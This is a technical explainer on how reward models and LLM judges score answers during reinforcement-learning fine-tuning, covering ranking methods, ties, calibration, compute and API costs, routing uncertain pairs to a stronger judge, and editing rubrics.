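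The call counts in the table come from the published algorithm because the paper describes them inconsistently. It says that ranking m answers within a group takes on the order of m log m calls, but the algorithm compares every pair, which takes m(m − 1)/2. Ranking against n references takes m × n calls. The paper presents this as the more efficient method, but for eight answers it takes fewer calls only with three references or fewer, and the experiments used eight. The reported training times don't match the call counts either. Training took 13.2 hours with ranking within the group and 10.6 hours with ranking against references, although the second method makes more than twice as many calls. One pass over the 7,500 training prompts would take 210,000 calls for ranking within the group and 3.84 million for ranking against references with voting, so call counts are a better starting point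 for budgeting than the reported times.

The software also has to resolve circular verdicts before it can rank the answers. Suppose that in eight votes per pair, A beats B 8–0, B beats C 7–1, and C beats A 5–3. The software picks the order that overrules the fewest votes, which is A, B, C with six. B, C, A would overrule twelve and C, A, B would overrule ten. With many answers, it uses a faster approximate search. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 1.9 points with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.6 with the smaller one.

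Ranking within the group discards how far apart the answers are in quality, a drawback that the benchmark scores don't show. Once the software has put eight answers in a full order, their rewards are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0. GRPO then gives the top answer an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, whether the answers differ enormously or hardly at all. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that win counts reflect how far apart two answers are in quality. The average reward is also 3.5 wins in every group, so the reward curve stays flat even if the policy improves.

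The number of wins against fixed references rises as the policy improves, so developers can use it to track progress. But once the policy beats all eight references every time, every answer scores 8 and the developer needs stronger references. Adding more references may not help, because in tests with the smaller judge, 8 or 16 already gave most of the benefit, and performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256.

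### Ties and saturated scores

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove a related result for a judge that supplies only part of the reward. In their system, the policy writes a plan, a frozen model turns the plan into code, and tests check the code. Half of the reward is the test result, and the other half is a quality score for the plan multiplied by how much the plan raises the frozen model's chance of passing.

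Let q be the chance of passing with a given plan and q₀ the chance without any plan. If the judge gives every plan in the group the same quality score c, the expected reward is

0.5 × (1 + c) × q − 0.5 × c × q₀.

Since c and q₀ are the same for the whole group, subtracting the mean removes the second term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + c. Only q then distinguishes the plans, so the judge contributes no signal.

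This nearly happened in practice when Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a detailed rubric and it gave 573 of 600 plans a perfect score. If this judge had been the only scorer and its lower scores had been distributed at random, about 69% of groups of eight would have contained only perfect scores. The system trained with this judge solved 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks, close to the 52.3% it reached when the tests alone supplied the reward. A small scorer trained to tell good plans from subtly flawed ones for the same problem raised the figure to 54.9%.

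Partial ties are more common than uniform groups. Suppose six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 54%, but the policy still learns from the group to avoid the two worst answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the baseline format, 26–38% of pairs were tied and 3–8% of groups were uniform.

Replacing true or false with a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion reduced tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and uniform groups in seven. Ratings also gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with the 20-billion-parameter judge but only three of eight with the smaller one. Yet the larger judge agreed less with three stronger models when it gave ratings than when it gave true-or-false verdicts. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because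 a rating that misses by one point still gets 90% credit. Even so, a format can train a better policy without being more accurate, because it separates answers that a coarser format would treat as equal.

A high tie rate can warn of a problem, but it predicts test performance poorly. When the smaller judge scored whole rubrics at once on science questions, the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for one policy, and that policy's test scores fell slightly. When the larger judge was asked for only a verdict on medical questions, the share rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, but the policy did just as well as before (0.262 and 0.323 on the two tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321). Each tie rate comes from the first 80 training steps of a single run.

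Before training, a developer can sample eight answers to each of a hundred or so prompts, score them, and count the tied pairs and the groups in which all eight scores are the same. To check whether the scores carry any information, the developer can have an independent grader compare the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a single ordinary answer. When Zhang and colleagues used judges this way, the selected answer was better by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 when chosen from four answers, and by 17.2 when chosen from forty.

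### Order effects

To offset position bias, a judge can compare two answers in both orders, and the software must then combine the results. If the judge gives an answer a 0.80 chance of being better when it comes first and a 0.50 chance when it comes second, the software can average the two to get 0.65. With written verdicts, it can declare a winner only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie.

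The order of options can also affect pointwise verdicts if the prompt lists the possible answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), the judge reads a maths solution and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers ask twice, once with the options in each order, and average the probabilities. When they skipped this step for an ordinary 27-billion-parameter language model, its accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another. A version of the model with an output layer trained to make choices lost at most 0.8 points.

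Wang and colleagues instead assign the two answers to the two positions at random, which takes no extra calls. The bias then favours neither answer on average, but it still affects each individual comparison. Voting does not remove the bias if every vote uses the same order, so it is better to split eight votes into four in each order.

### Calibrated scores

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right: of all the answers that score 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrate a judge's probability p with the formula

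reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry loss. They chose the two numbers a and b to fit 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept them fixed during training. (The paper's summary mentions about a hundred labels, which was enough in their tests on fixed datasets.) For the model with the trained output layer, a was 1.036 and b was −0.556, so a probability of 0.80 became a reward of 0.71. The ordinary language model was more overconfident, and its 0.80 became 0.55.

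As long as *a* is positive, calibration changes the gaps between answers' scores but not their order. Standard GRPO largely discards the size of those gaps, so Agnihotri and Kapoor used the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, in which scores that barely differ lead to smaller updates. Calibration also makes scores comparable between prompts, which Bradley–Terry scores are not.

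The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems and changed only the reward between runs. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 72.2%. It rose to 72.8% with random rewards, 75.5% with an ordinary language model as judge, 76.8% with a specially trained judge, and 76.9% when a program checked answers against the official solutions. The specially trained judge came within 0.1 percentage points of the program, although neither judge saw those solutions. On the policy's own answers, the specially trained judge's scores differed from the true success rate by 0.074 on average, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141.

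It is unclear how much of this comes from calibration, because both judges calibrated their scores and averaged them over the two option orders, and no run omitted either step. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies could also be chance (p = 0.16), and each result comes from one training run. Better scores had limited room to help because in 57% of groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the trained model.

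Calibration can also fail when the prompts change. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the judge on labelled answers to problems of mixed difficulty, but in a second experiment they trained only on problems that the policy usually got wrong. The judge gave these answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the official solutions, a gap that could again be due to chance. They propose recalibrating on about a hundred answers to hard problems, but have not yet tested this.

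## What scoring costs during training, and how to cut it

Training calls the scorer so often that small costs per answer add up. A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, needs 1,024,000 scores. A classifier with 8 billion parameters can produce them for about $34 in rented computing. Scoring the same answers with a judge that explains each verdict costs between about $100 and $19,000, depending on the model. Most of the difference comes from the text the judge writes, so developers can save by choosing a cheaper judge, having it write less, or calling it less often.

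### Why writing takes longer than reading

For each token it reads or writes, a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and an answer has 700. An 8-billion-parameter classifier processes these 1,000 tokens once, which takes 16 trillion operations. A judge of the same size also processes 200 tokens of criteria and instructions, then generates a verdict of 1,000 tokens. Its total is 2,200 tokens and 35 trillion operations, only 2.2 times as many as the classifier.

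The waiting times differ far more. The classifier has the whole answer from the start, so the chip can process all the tokens together. At 400 trillion operations a second, this takes 0.04 seconds. The judge writes its tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must fetch all the model's weights from memory, and 8 billion weights at two bytes each come to 16 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 chip can fetch about 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes 4.8 milliseconds and the whole verdict takes 4.8 seconds, 120 times as long as the classifier.

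The arithmetic for one token would take only 0.04 milliseconds, so the chip spends over 99% of each step waiting for memory. Servers use this spare capacity to write many verdicts at once, since one fetch of the weights can serve all of them. A chip writing 64 verdicts together, at 10 milliseconds a step, produces 6,400 tokens a second instead of about 200. Each verdict now takes ten seconds, but its cost falls by a factor of about 30.

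*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7.5-billion-parameter classifier took 39 milliseconds per answer when it scored one answer at a time. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, September 2025) reports under 0.1 seconds per task for scalar reward models, which return a single number, and over 10 seconds for reasoning judges. The *RLBFF* figures are round bounds. Model size does not explain the gap between them, since NVIDIA's scalar model had 70 billion parameters and its reasoning judge had 32 billion.

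### The price of a million verdicts

A verdict of 1,000 tokens is of moderate length. An 8-billion-parameter rubric judge tested by Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, wrote 582 to 721 tokens on average, depending on the test set, and some reasoning judges write thousands. The bill from a provider is

cost = verdicts × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price).

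Over the example run, the judge reads 1.23 billion tokens and writes 1.02 billion. The bill in dollars is therefore 1,229 times a provider's current price per million input tokens, plus 1,024 times its price per million output tokens.

The table uses September 2025 prices that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took from the marketplace OpenRouter. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, cost $0.018 per million input tokens and $0.072 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight reasoning model, cost $0.40 and $2. Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. Newer models have since appeared, but these prices show how much the choice of judge affects cost. The last column assumes that the developer rents chips at $3 an hour and generates 64 verdicts at a time on each.

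| Scoring method | Scores or verdicts | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Self-hosted 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1.02 million | – | – | – | $34 |
| Judge, 10-token verdicts | 1.02 million | $23 | – | $3,840 | $42 |
| Judge, 1,000-token verdicts | 1.02 million | $96 | $2,540 | $19,000 | $174 |
| Judge, all 28 pairs in each group | 3.58 million | $381 | $9,890 | $74,200 | $694 |
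| Judge, all pairs in both orders | 7.17 million | $761 | $19,800 | $148,000 | $1,390 |

DeepSeek-R1 has no price for short verdicts because it always reasons first. For the other models, cutting the verdict to ten tokens lowers the cost by about four-fifths. A self-hosted judge that gives short verdicts costs only $8 more than the classifier, and most of that difference comes from processing the criteria.

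Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight costs about four times as much as scoring each answer separately, because it takes 3.5 times as many calls and each call includes two answers. The most accurate ranking method in *RRC* used 512 comparisons per prompt. In this example, that method would take 65.5 million comparisons and cost about $12,700 on self-hosted chips or $181,000 at DeepSeek-R1's prices. Judging one criterion per call can also multiply the cost by up to ten for a rubric with ten criteria.

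The self-hosted judge needs 58 chip-hours to write its 1,000-token verdicts, and the classifier needs 11. Real servers may be much slower. Yuan and colleagues report times and verdict lengths that put their explicit judge at about 4,400 tokens a second on eight chips. At that speed, the example run would take 517 chip-hours and cost $1,550, or 16 times as much as renting the larger Qwen3-32B. Timing a judge on a few thousand answers first would help a developer check whether hosting it will save money.

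### When a classifier pays for itself

A classifier costs little to run, but someone has to pay for its labels. If F is the cost of the labels, J the judge's cost per run and c the classifier's, the classifier becomes cheaper after

F / (J − c) runs.

At the prices given earlier, 10,000 human labels cost $5,000 and the same number of AI labels costs $500. Training an 8-billion-parameter classifier on them adds only a few dollars of computing. With 1,000-token pointwise verdicts, the break-even points are:

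| Judge | Cost per run | Runs to break even, human labels | Runs to break even, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $19,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2,540 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Self-hosted, 8 billion parameters | $174 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | $96 | 81 | 8 |

The classifier pays for itself during the first run if it replaces an expensive proprietary judge, but a developer who buys human labels may never recover the cost if the alternative is a cheap open-weight judge. These figures assume that one set of labels lasts for every run. If the policy drifts so far that each run needs another $5,000 of labels, the classifier is cheaper than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more expensive than the other three judges.

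Training a judge also adds a fixed cost. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used 24 node-hours to train their fastest reward model and 512 to train their reasoning judge, on nodes with eight H100 chips each. At $3 per chip-hour, the fast model cost $576 to train and the judge about $12,300. The fast model learned to predict "Yes" or "No" in one pass through the data. The judge was trained by reinforcement learning, which took three passes and generated eight reasoned verdicts per prompt.

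### Request limits and idle chips

A rented judge can also delay training, because many providers limit how many requests a customer can send. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a remote DeepSeek-R1 service that handled 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the 1,024 verdicts for one training step take just over five minutes, and 1,000 steps take 85 hours. If eight chips for the policy sit idle during that time, they cost another $2,050, nearly as much as the verdicts. Comparing all pairs in both orders would take 25 days.

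Self-hosting the judge removes the limit, but training still has to wait for the scores. On eight chips, the classifier scores a step's answers in about 5 seconds. The judge takes 26 seconds with good batching and nearly four minutes at the speed Yuan's group measured. The policy can generate its next answers while the judge scores the previous ones, which avoids some of the wait. However, the policy then trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself, which can make training less stable.

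### Using a cheaper judge

A cheap judge can be enough when the judging is easy. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search the web and answer factual questions. Every question came with a correct answer, so the judge only had to decide whether the model's answer meant the same thing.

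Many earlier projects had scored answers with a program, based on how many words they shared with the correct answer. It gave 0.67 to "June 3, 1943" when the correct date was 2 June 1943, and 0 to "56,000" when the reference answer was "56000". Training on verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead produced a much better policy.

Flash-Lite costs one-fifth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that graded the final results, and was almost as accurate on this task. The two gave the same verdict on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. The researchers read all 28 disagreements and found Flash-Lite wrong in 15 (too strict in 11, too lenient in four) and Flash wrong in 13. Both models could have made the same mistake on some of the other 1,148 answers, although a separate check of 100 of Flash's verdicts by hand found strong agreement.

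Wan and colleagues also trained with OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano as the judge, which cost half as much as Flash-Lite for input and the same for output. They saw no clear difference in the resulting policy.

These results apply to short answers with a known reference. Deciding whether "Trojans" and "the Trojan side" mean the same thing is much easier than deciding whether a refusal is reasonable, and Wan and colleagues note that open-ended questions would be harder to reward. A developer can run the same test on open-ended questions by having a cheap and an expensive judge score about a thousand of the policy's answers, then reading every answer on which they disagree.

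Using a smaller judge doesn't reduce computing if it needs many more calls. The 3-billion-parameter judge in *RRC* outperformed the larger one only when it made 512 calls per prompt, compared with the larger judge's eight. This took about 24 times as much computing, assuming their verdicts were equally long.

### Compressing the judge's reasoning

Yuan and colleagues keep the judge's intermediate reasoning but replace the words with a shorter series of internal steps. Their judge, LatentGRM, compares two answers using a rubric.

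An ordinary judge picks one token at each step and takes that token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) as input for the next. LatentGRM instead feeds back a weighted mixture of the embeddings of its ten most likely tokens, such as 60% "incorrect", 30% "incomplete" and 10% other tokens. A mixture can carry more information than a single token, so the judge needs fewer steps.

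Training has two stages:

1. Software cuts 35,612 written evaluations into pieces of about eight tokens, preferably at the end of a sentence or clause. One model compresses the text up to each cut into a mixture, and another learns to write the rest of the evaluation and the verdict from the mixtures so far. This forces the mixtures to keep the information that the verdict depends on.
2. The judge learns to produce the same series of mixtures from only the prompt, rubric and two answers, and then to give its verdict.

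Yuan and colleagues compared this judge with one that wrote its reasoning in full, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model and training data for both. LatentGRM took 64 to 79 steps per verdict, about nine times fewer than the other judge's 582 to 721. Total time fell less, by a factor of 6.1 to 7.0, partly because both judges still have to read the prompt. When the researchers forced both judges to take exactly 50 steps, their times differed by less than 2%, so the mixtures themselves do not slow the server down.

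LatentGRM was also slightly more accurate on average than the written judge. Across eight test sets, it averaged 69.0% against 68.1% with five votes per comparison, and 66.7% against 65.0% with one vote.

A simpler alternative did almost as well. The researchers also trained a judge on the same data to give its verdict immediately, with no reasoning of any kind. They tested it on four of the eight sets:

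| Judge | Average accuracy, one vote | Average accuracy, five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Written reasoning | 67.4% | 72.1% |
| LatentGRM | 70.4% | 73.5% |

With one vote, the immediate verdicts were more accurate than those with written reasoning and nearly as accurate as LatentGRM's. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, however, LatentGRM led by 3.3 points with one vote and 5.6 with five. A developer could therefore try training a judge to give immediate verdicts before trying LatentGRM, which is more complicated.

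Compressed reasoning is also harder to audit, because nobody can read a mixture of embeddings. One test suggests that LatentGRM still follows its rubric. In 398 comparisons, the researchers changed one criterion to favour a particular answer, for example by asking for rich detail instead of brevity. The judge's preference moved towards that answer by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, which σ converts to a probability (0 becomes 50%). When they restored the original rubric but kept the mixtures produced under the edited one, the preference still moved by 2.75, so the mixtures must carry information about the criteria.

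A separate model can translate the mixtures back into text. In a test, it recovered almost perfectly whether each criterion was met, with a macro-F1 of 0.989. But the test used mixtures compressed from existing written evaluations, not ones the judge had produced, so it is weaker evidence of how well an auditor could check the judge during training.

The method also requires a modified server and access to the model's weights, which rules out most rented judges. Yuan and colleagues did not use LatentGRM to train a policy.

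### Calling the judge only when the classifier is unsure

A classifier handles most familiar answers well, so a developer can reserve the expensive judge for unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues built a system that does this automatically. Their classifier has 8 billion parameters and compares two answers in one pass, giving a score that is positive if it prefers the first and negative if it prefers the second. They trained it on 6,766 preference pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, with each pair in both orders.

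The system calls the judge only when a pair of answers is unlike anything in the training data, because the classifier's score may then be meaningless even if it is large. If the classifier is unsure because two answers are about equally good, the system skips the call, since people would disagree as well and a stronger judge would add little.

To measure it, the researchers used a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process). It limits how much the network's layers can distort distances, so that unusual inputs remain far from familiar ones in the model's internal state. The last layer turns that state into a list of numbers, φ. After training, one more pass through the data records which directions of φ the training pairs cover, in a matrix Σ. The uncertainty of a new pair is

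u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a constant that sets the scale. The quantity φᵀΣφ is small if many training pairs resemble the new one and large if few do.

For example, suppose there is only one feature, with φ and λ both equal to 1 and Σ equal to 1 / (1 + n), where n measures how much training data covers that feature. Then u is 1.005 when n is 100, and 1.41 when n is 0. The system calls the judge when u is above a threshold, and the researchers tried thresholds between 1.20 and 1.45. It also divides the classifier's preference score by u, which moves that score closer to zero on unfamiliar pairs.

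Measuring uncertainty this way would be harder with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Directly comparing two answers to the same prompt removes that constant.

When u exceeds the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers and picks a winner or declares a tie. The software treats a win as a probability close to 1, a loss as one close to 0 and a tie as 0.5, then converts these into score differences. With a probability of 0.99, a win becomes +4.6. An answer's reward is its average difference from the other answers in its group. If the classifier puts an answer 0.5 and 1.0 ahead of two others, and DeepSeek-R1 picks it over a third, its reward is (0.5 + 1.0 + 4.6) / 3 = 2.03. One verdict from the judge can therefore outweigh several from the classifier, depending on the probability chosen.

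#### Accuracy and time

The researchers tested the system on two sets of answer pairs with known winners. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs and RM-Bench has 11,943. Many of the RM-Bench pairs set a plain correct answer against a polished wrong one. For comparison, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Share sent to judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain | Time, random |
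|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
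| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

Sending a quarter of the pairs to the judge captured two-thirds of the possible improvement on RewardBench. A similar share captured only 43% of the possible improvement on RM-Bench, because the classifier was wrong so often that more pairs needed the judge. Most of the gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code. On safety questions, the classifier was already about as accurate as DeepSeek-R1 (91.2% against 92.0%).

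Uncertain pairs took longer to judge than random ones, which suggests that they are harder. Choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy for the same amount of time. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24.1% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and reached 90.6% accuracy, while sending it 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%.

The limit of 200 requests a minute accounts for most of the judge's recorded time. At that rate, sending all 2,985 RewardBench pairs takes at least 896 of the 1,113 seconds recorded. A service with a higher limit would make the judge look much faster but would not lower the bill. The times are also noisy. Raising the share of pairs sent to the judge from 24.1% to 42.5% added 551 requests, which should take at least 165 seconds at that limit, but the recorded time rose by only 69 seconds.

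#### Effect on the trained policy

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt. They used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but compares each answer's score with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval2 measure the win rate against a reference model, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

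| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before this training | 24.5 | 22.3 | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1 | 25.4 | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, by uncertainty | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5 | 25.7 | 7.71 |
| 9.0%, by uncertainty | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.63 |
| 9.3%, at random | 27.7 | 25.1 | 7.41 |
| 18.3%, by uncertainty | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5 | 26.0 | 7.45 |

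Choosing pairs by uncertainty beat choosing them at random in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small. On Arena-Hard, the best policy scored 1.7 points higher than the one trained with the classifier alone. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so a score near 29% has a margin of error of about four points.

Calling DeepSeek-R1 on randomly chosen comparisons sometimes produced a worse policy than never calling it, even though it is more accurate than the classifier. This could be chance, or it could come from mixing the judge's all-or-nothing verdicts with the classifier's smaller numbers, which makes an answer's reward depend partly on which of its comparisons went to the judge.

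The experiment did not train a policy on the judge alone, so it cannot show how much of the judge's benefit the cheaper system keeps. Training one would have required about 117,000 verdicts, which would have taken just under ten hours at 200 requests a minute. At 1,000 tokens per verdict and September 2025 prices, the verdicts would have cost about $320.

#### What routing saves

The savings depend on group size because this system compares pairs of answers. In the worked example with groups of eight, sending 20% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $1,980, instead of $9,890 for all of them. The classifier would also have to process every pair in both orders, which adds about $410 and brings the total to $2,390. Having DeepSeek-R1 score every answer separately would cost only slightly more, at $2,540. Putting the same number of answers in groups of four reduces the number of pairs, and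 the total falls to about $1,020.

The right threshold also depends on the answers being scored. At 1.35, the system sent 24.1% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 6.6% of training pairs. A developer can instead measure u on a sample of the policy's answers and set the threshold so that the expected number of judge calls fits the budget. If the policy later drifts towards answers unlike the classifier's training data, the share of calls should rise, which increases the cost but is also a sign that the classifier is becoming outdated.

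*Diffusion Reward Models* offers an alternative to SNGP for finding doubtful cases. Its model produces 32 scores for each answer, each refined from random noise, and a wide spread among them signals doubt. The extra scoring raised the time per answer from 39 to 64 milliseconds. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers set aside the most doubtful 30% of pairs. A developer could send those pairs to a judge, though the researchers did not.

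The judge's verdicts remain useful after the policy has learned from them. Xu and colleagues suggest adding them to the classifier's training data, or sending the most uncertain pairs to people. Their largest run produced 21,363 verdicts on pairs unfamiliar to the classifier, three times as many pairs as it was originally trained on.

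## Changing the criteria after the scorer is built

Developers often learn what they want from a model only after they have built its scorer. Suppose users complain that a model tells them to see a doctor when they ask how to stretch before a run. The developer decides that the model should not give unrequested medical warnings unless the question suggests real danger. With an LLM judge, adding this rule takes a day or two and costs a few hundred dollars, mostly for checking. Retraining a classifier on human labels takes about a month and costs several thousand dollars. With either scorer, establishing whether it applies the new rule is harder than making the change.

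### Editing the judge's rubric

The developer first writes a criterion that the judge can mark true or false, such as "The answer contains a medical warning that the user did not request and the question does not call for". If the rubric's positive weights are 5 and 3 and the new criterion has a weight of −2, a needless warning lowers an otherwise perfect answer's score from 1 to 0.75.

Next, the developer labels a few hundred answers by hand and compares the judge's verdicts with the labels. The set needs some questions where a warning is right, such as one about chest pain, or a judge that marks every warning as a mistake will pass. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI labelled 518 answers for this purpose. They went through a few rounds of reading the judge's mistakes and revising its prompts. The largest judge model they tried matched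 93.6% of the labels, and the smallest matched 43.8%.

Editing one criterion in a judge's rubric may also change its verdicts on the others. To check, the developer can score 1,000 ordinary answers twice with the old rubric and once with the new one. If the two old runs agree on 96% of verdicts on the unedited criteria, but the old and new rubrics agree on only 91%, the edit accounts for about five points of disagreement. The developer should then read the changed verdicts to see whether they mostly go one way. Random changes add noise to the reward, but a consistent shift, such as stricter marking of accuracy, will train a different policy. If the judge marks each criterion in a separate call, the edit leaves the prompts for the other criteria unchanged, and this problem doesn't arise.

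Labelling 300 answers at a minute each takes five hours and costs $300 at $60 an hour. Testing three drafts of the criterion on those answers and running the 1,000-answer check takes 3,900 verdicts. With 1,200 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per verdict, the verdicts cost about $0.40 in total with Qwen3-32B, $10 with DeepSeek-R1 and $73 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at September 2025 prices.

### How much wording alone can change

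Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change a judge's verdicts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five versions of each judging prompt. One version asked whether a response was "understandable", and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.89 when a judge received the same prompt five times, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. People who rated answers under the different wordings reached 0.80.

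Some of the variation may reflect real differences in meaning, since annotators rated the pairs of prompts an average of only 76 out of 100 for whether they asked for the same task. Judgments varied less when the criterion was concrete. The κ was 0.69 for whether an answer was faithful to the supplied evidence, compared with 0.26 for the overall quality of a reply in a conversation.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from the judge's own noise. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings, and repeated each prompt unchanged. They then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself from its agreement between wordings. They did not interpret the result if a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because rewording can't lower such a judge's agreement much further, which can make it look misleadingly stable. Rewording reduced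 agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, where it was roughly three times the next largest. It was still the largest when the researchers reduced the ratings to two classes, so the vagueness of "coherence" may matter more than the length of the scale. Larger models in the same family were not reliably more stable.

These results support leaving a working scorer alone. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully reworded or restructured judge prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation. A frozen classifier has no prompt to edit, so it gives the same answer the same score each time, and a developer can compare runs made months apart. A judge can be nearly as stable if the developer freezes its prompt and settings and the model's owner does not change the model.

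Averaging over several prompt wordings also makes a judge more consistent, but five wordings cost five times as much as one. Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the benefit for about twice the cost of a single prompt by using the extra wordings selectively.

### A test set that missed the problem

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives a small measured example of changing what a judge reads. Yu trained small neural networks to land a simulated spacecraft, using only the rankings of an LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judge ranked several flights from text descriptions. Its instructions required the spacecraft to finish on the left half of the landing pad, which the simulator's usual reward does not require.

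In a test before training, the judge chose the left landing in 98% of left–right pairs. Yet in all five training runs, every flight ended in a crash. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, a case the test had not covered. The descriptions also left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

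Yu added those details and trained again. The judge's accuracy on pairs of clearly different crashes rose only from 74% to 78%, and on nearly equal crashes it stayed close to chance. But 27% of flights now landed, with wide variation across the five runs, compared with 92% when training used error-free comparisons. Of the flights that didn't crash, 99% finished on the left, compared with 52% under the usual reward. Training with the judge therefore worked much better for the new requirement than for landing itself. Each run cost about $5.

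Yu had earlier corrected the first descriptions, which called some craft "still flying" when they were already standing on their legs, but this had no measurable effect on accuracy. The size of an edit therefore does not reliably predict its effect. For the medical rule, the test set should include the answers that the policy currently writes, even if nearly all of them contain warnings.

### Switching during a run

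A developer who finds the problem halfway through a run can restart with the new rubric or switch to it and continue. Switching keeps the training already done, and it works with GRPO because GRPO compares answers only within a group, so long as every answer in a group is scored with the same version of the rubric. Otherwise, two identical answers with needless warnings could score 1 and 0.75, and training would treat one as better than the other.

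The reward curve will jump when the rubric changes. To relate the rewards before and after the change, the developer can score a fixed set of answers with both versions and record which version produced each reward. The developer can also keep the old rubric to compare the finished policy with earlier ones.

The policy may learn a new rule very slowly if nearly all its answers break it. If 99% of answers contain a needless warning, only 8% of groups of eight include an answer without one, and the criterion has no effect in the remaining groups. If 90% contain a warning, the share of groups with at least one answer that follows the rule rises to 57%. Fine-tuning the policy on some good examples first can help it begin to learn the rule. Mu and colleagues did this with model-written examples of ideal answers.

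### Retraining the classifier

For a classifier, the developer writes the rule as instructions for labellers, who then compare pairs of answers. Where the instructions have gaps, labellers use their own judgement, which shapes the preferences they record. In one of Mu's experiments, some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

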